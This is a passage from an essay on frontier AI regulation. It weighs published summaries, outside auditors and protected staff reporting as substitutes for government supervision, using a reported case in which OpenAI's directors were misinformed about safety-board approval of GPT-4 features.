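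Governments could avoid many of these difficulties by relying on published summaries, outside auditors and protected reporting by staff. If these worked well enough, supervision would not meet the test of necessity that Wills sets in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. The claim that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three GPT-4 features is a useful case for testing each substitute, assuming the press account of it is right.

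Published summaries are the cheapest substitute and the only one that lets the public judge for itself. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company could also publish a yearly account of how often its directors delayed a model and why. But a summary of the December 2022 meeting would probably have repeated the directors' mistaken belief that the panel had approved all three features. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations also warn that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

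Third-party auditors have wider support. Illinois has passed the first law requiring an annual outside audit of large AI developers, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check models. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI supports compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

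An auditor who tested the three GPT-4 features might have found all of them safe and never learned that the directors had received false information. The audit would have to cover the board's papers as well as the models to discover this. Such an auditor would do much of a supervisor's work but could not order the company to change anything. If the company chose and paid the auditor, it would have a reason to avoid the toughest one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

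Protected reporting can reveal things that no record contains, such as pressure on a tester to finish early. It relies on someone who knows about the problem, recognises it as one and is willing to take the risk of reporting it. In the GPT-4 case, the panel's members knew what they had approved, and the directors knew what Altman had told them. Perhaps only Altman could have known both, so there may have been no potential whistleblower. A supervisor would not have needed one, because it could have compared the two records. Formal protection may not reassure staff either, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 and the two sides still disagree about why.

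These substitutes would also make a supervisor's job easier. The law could require outside auditors to send their reports to the supervisor and the board on the same day. The supervisor would then have a record of when the board received a warning, and examiners could look for the directors' response in the next set of minutes.
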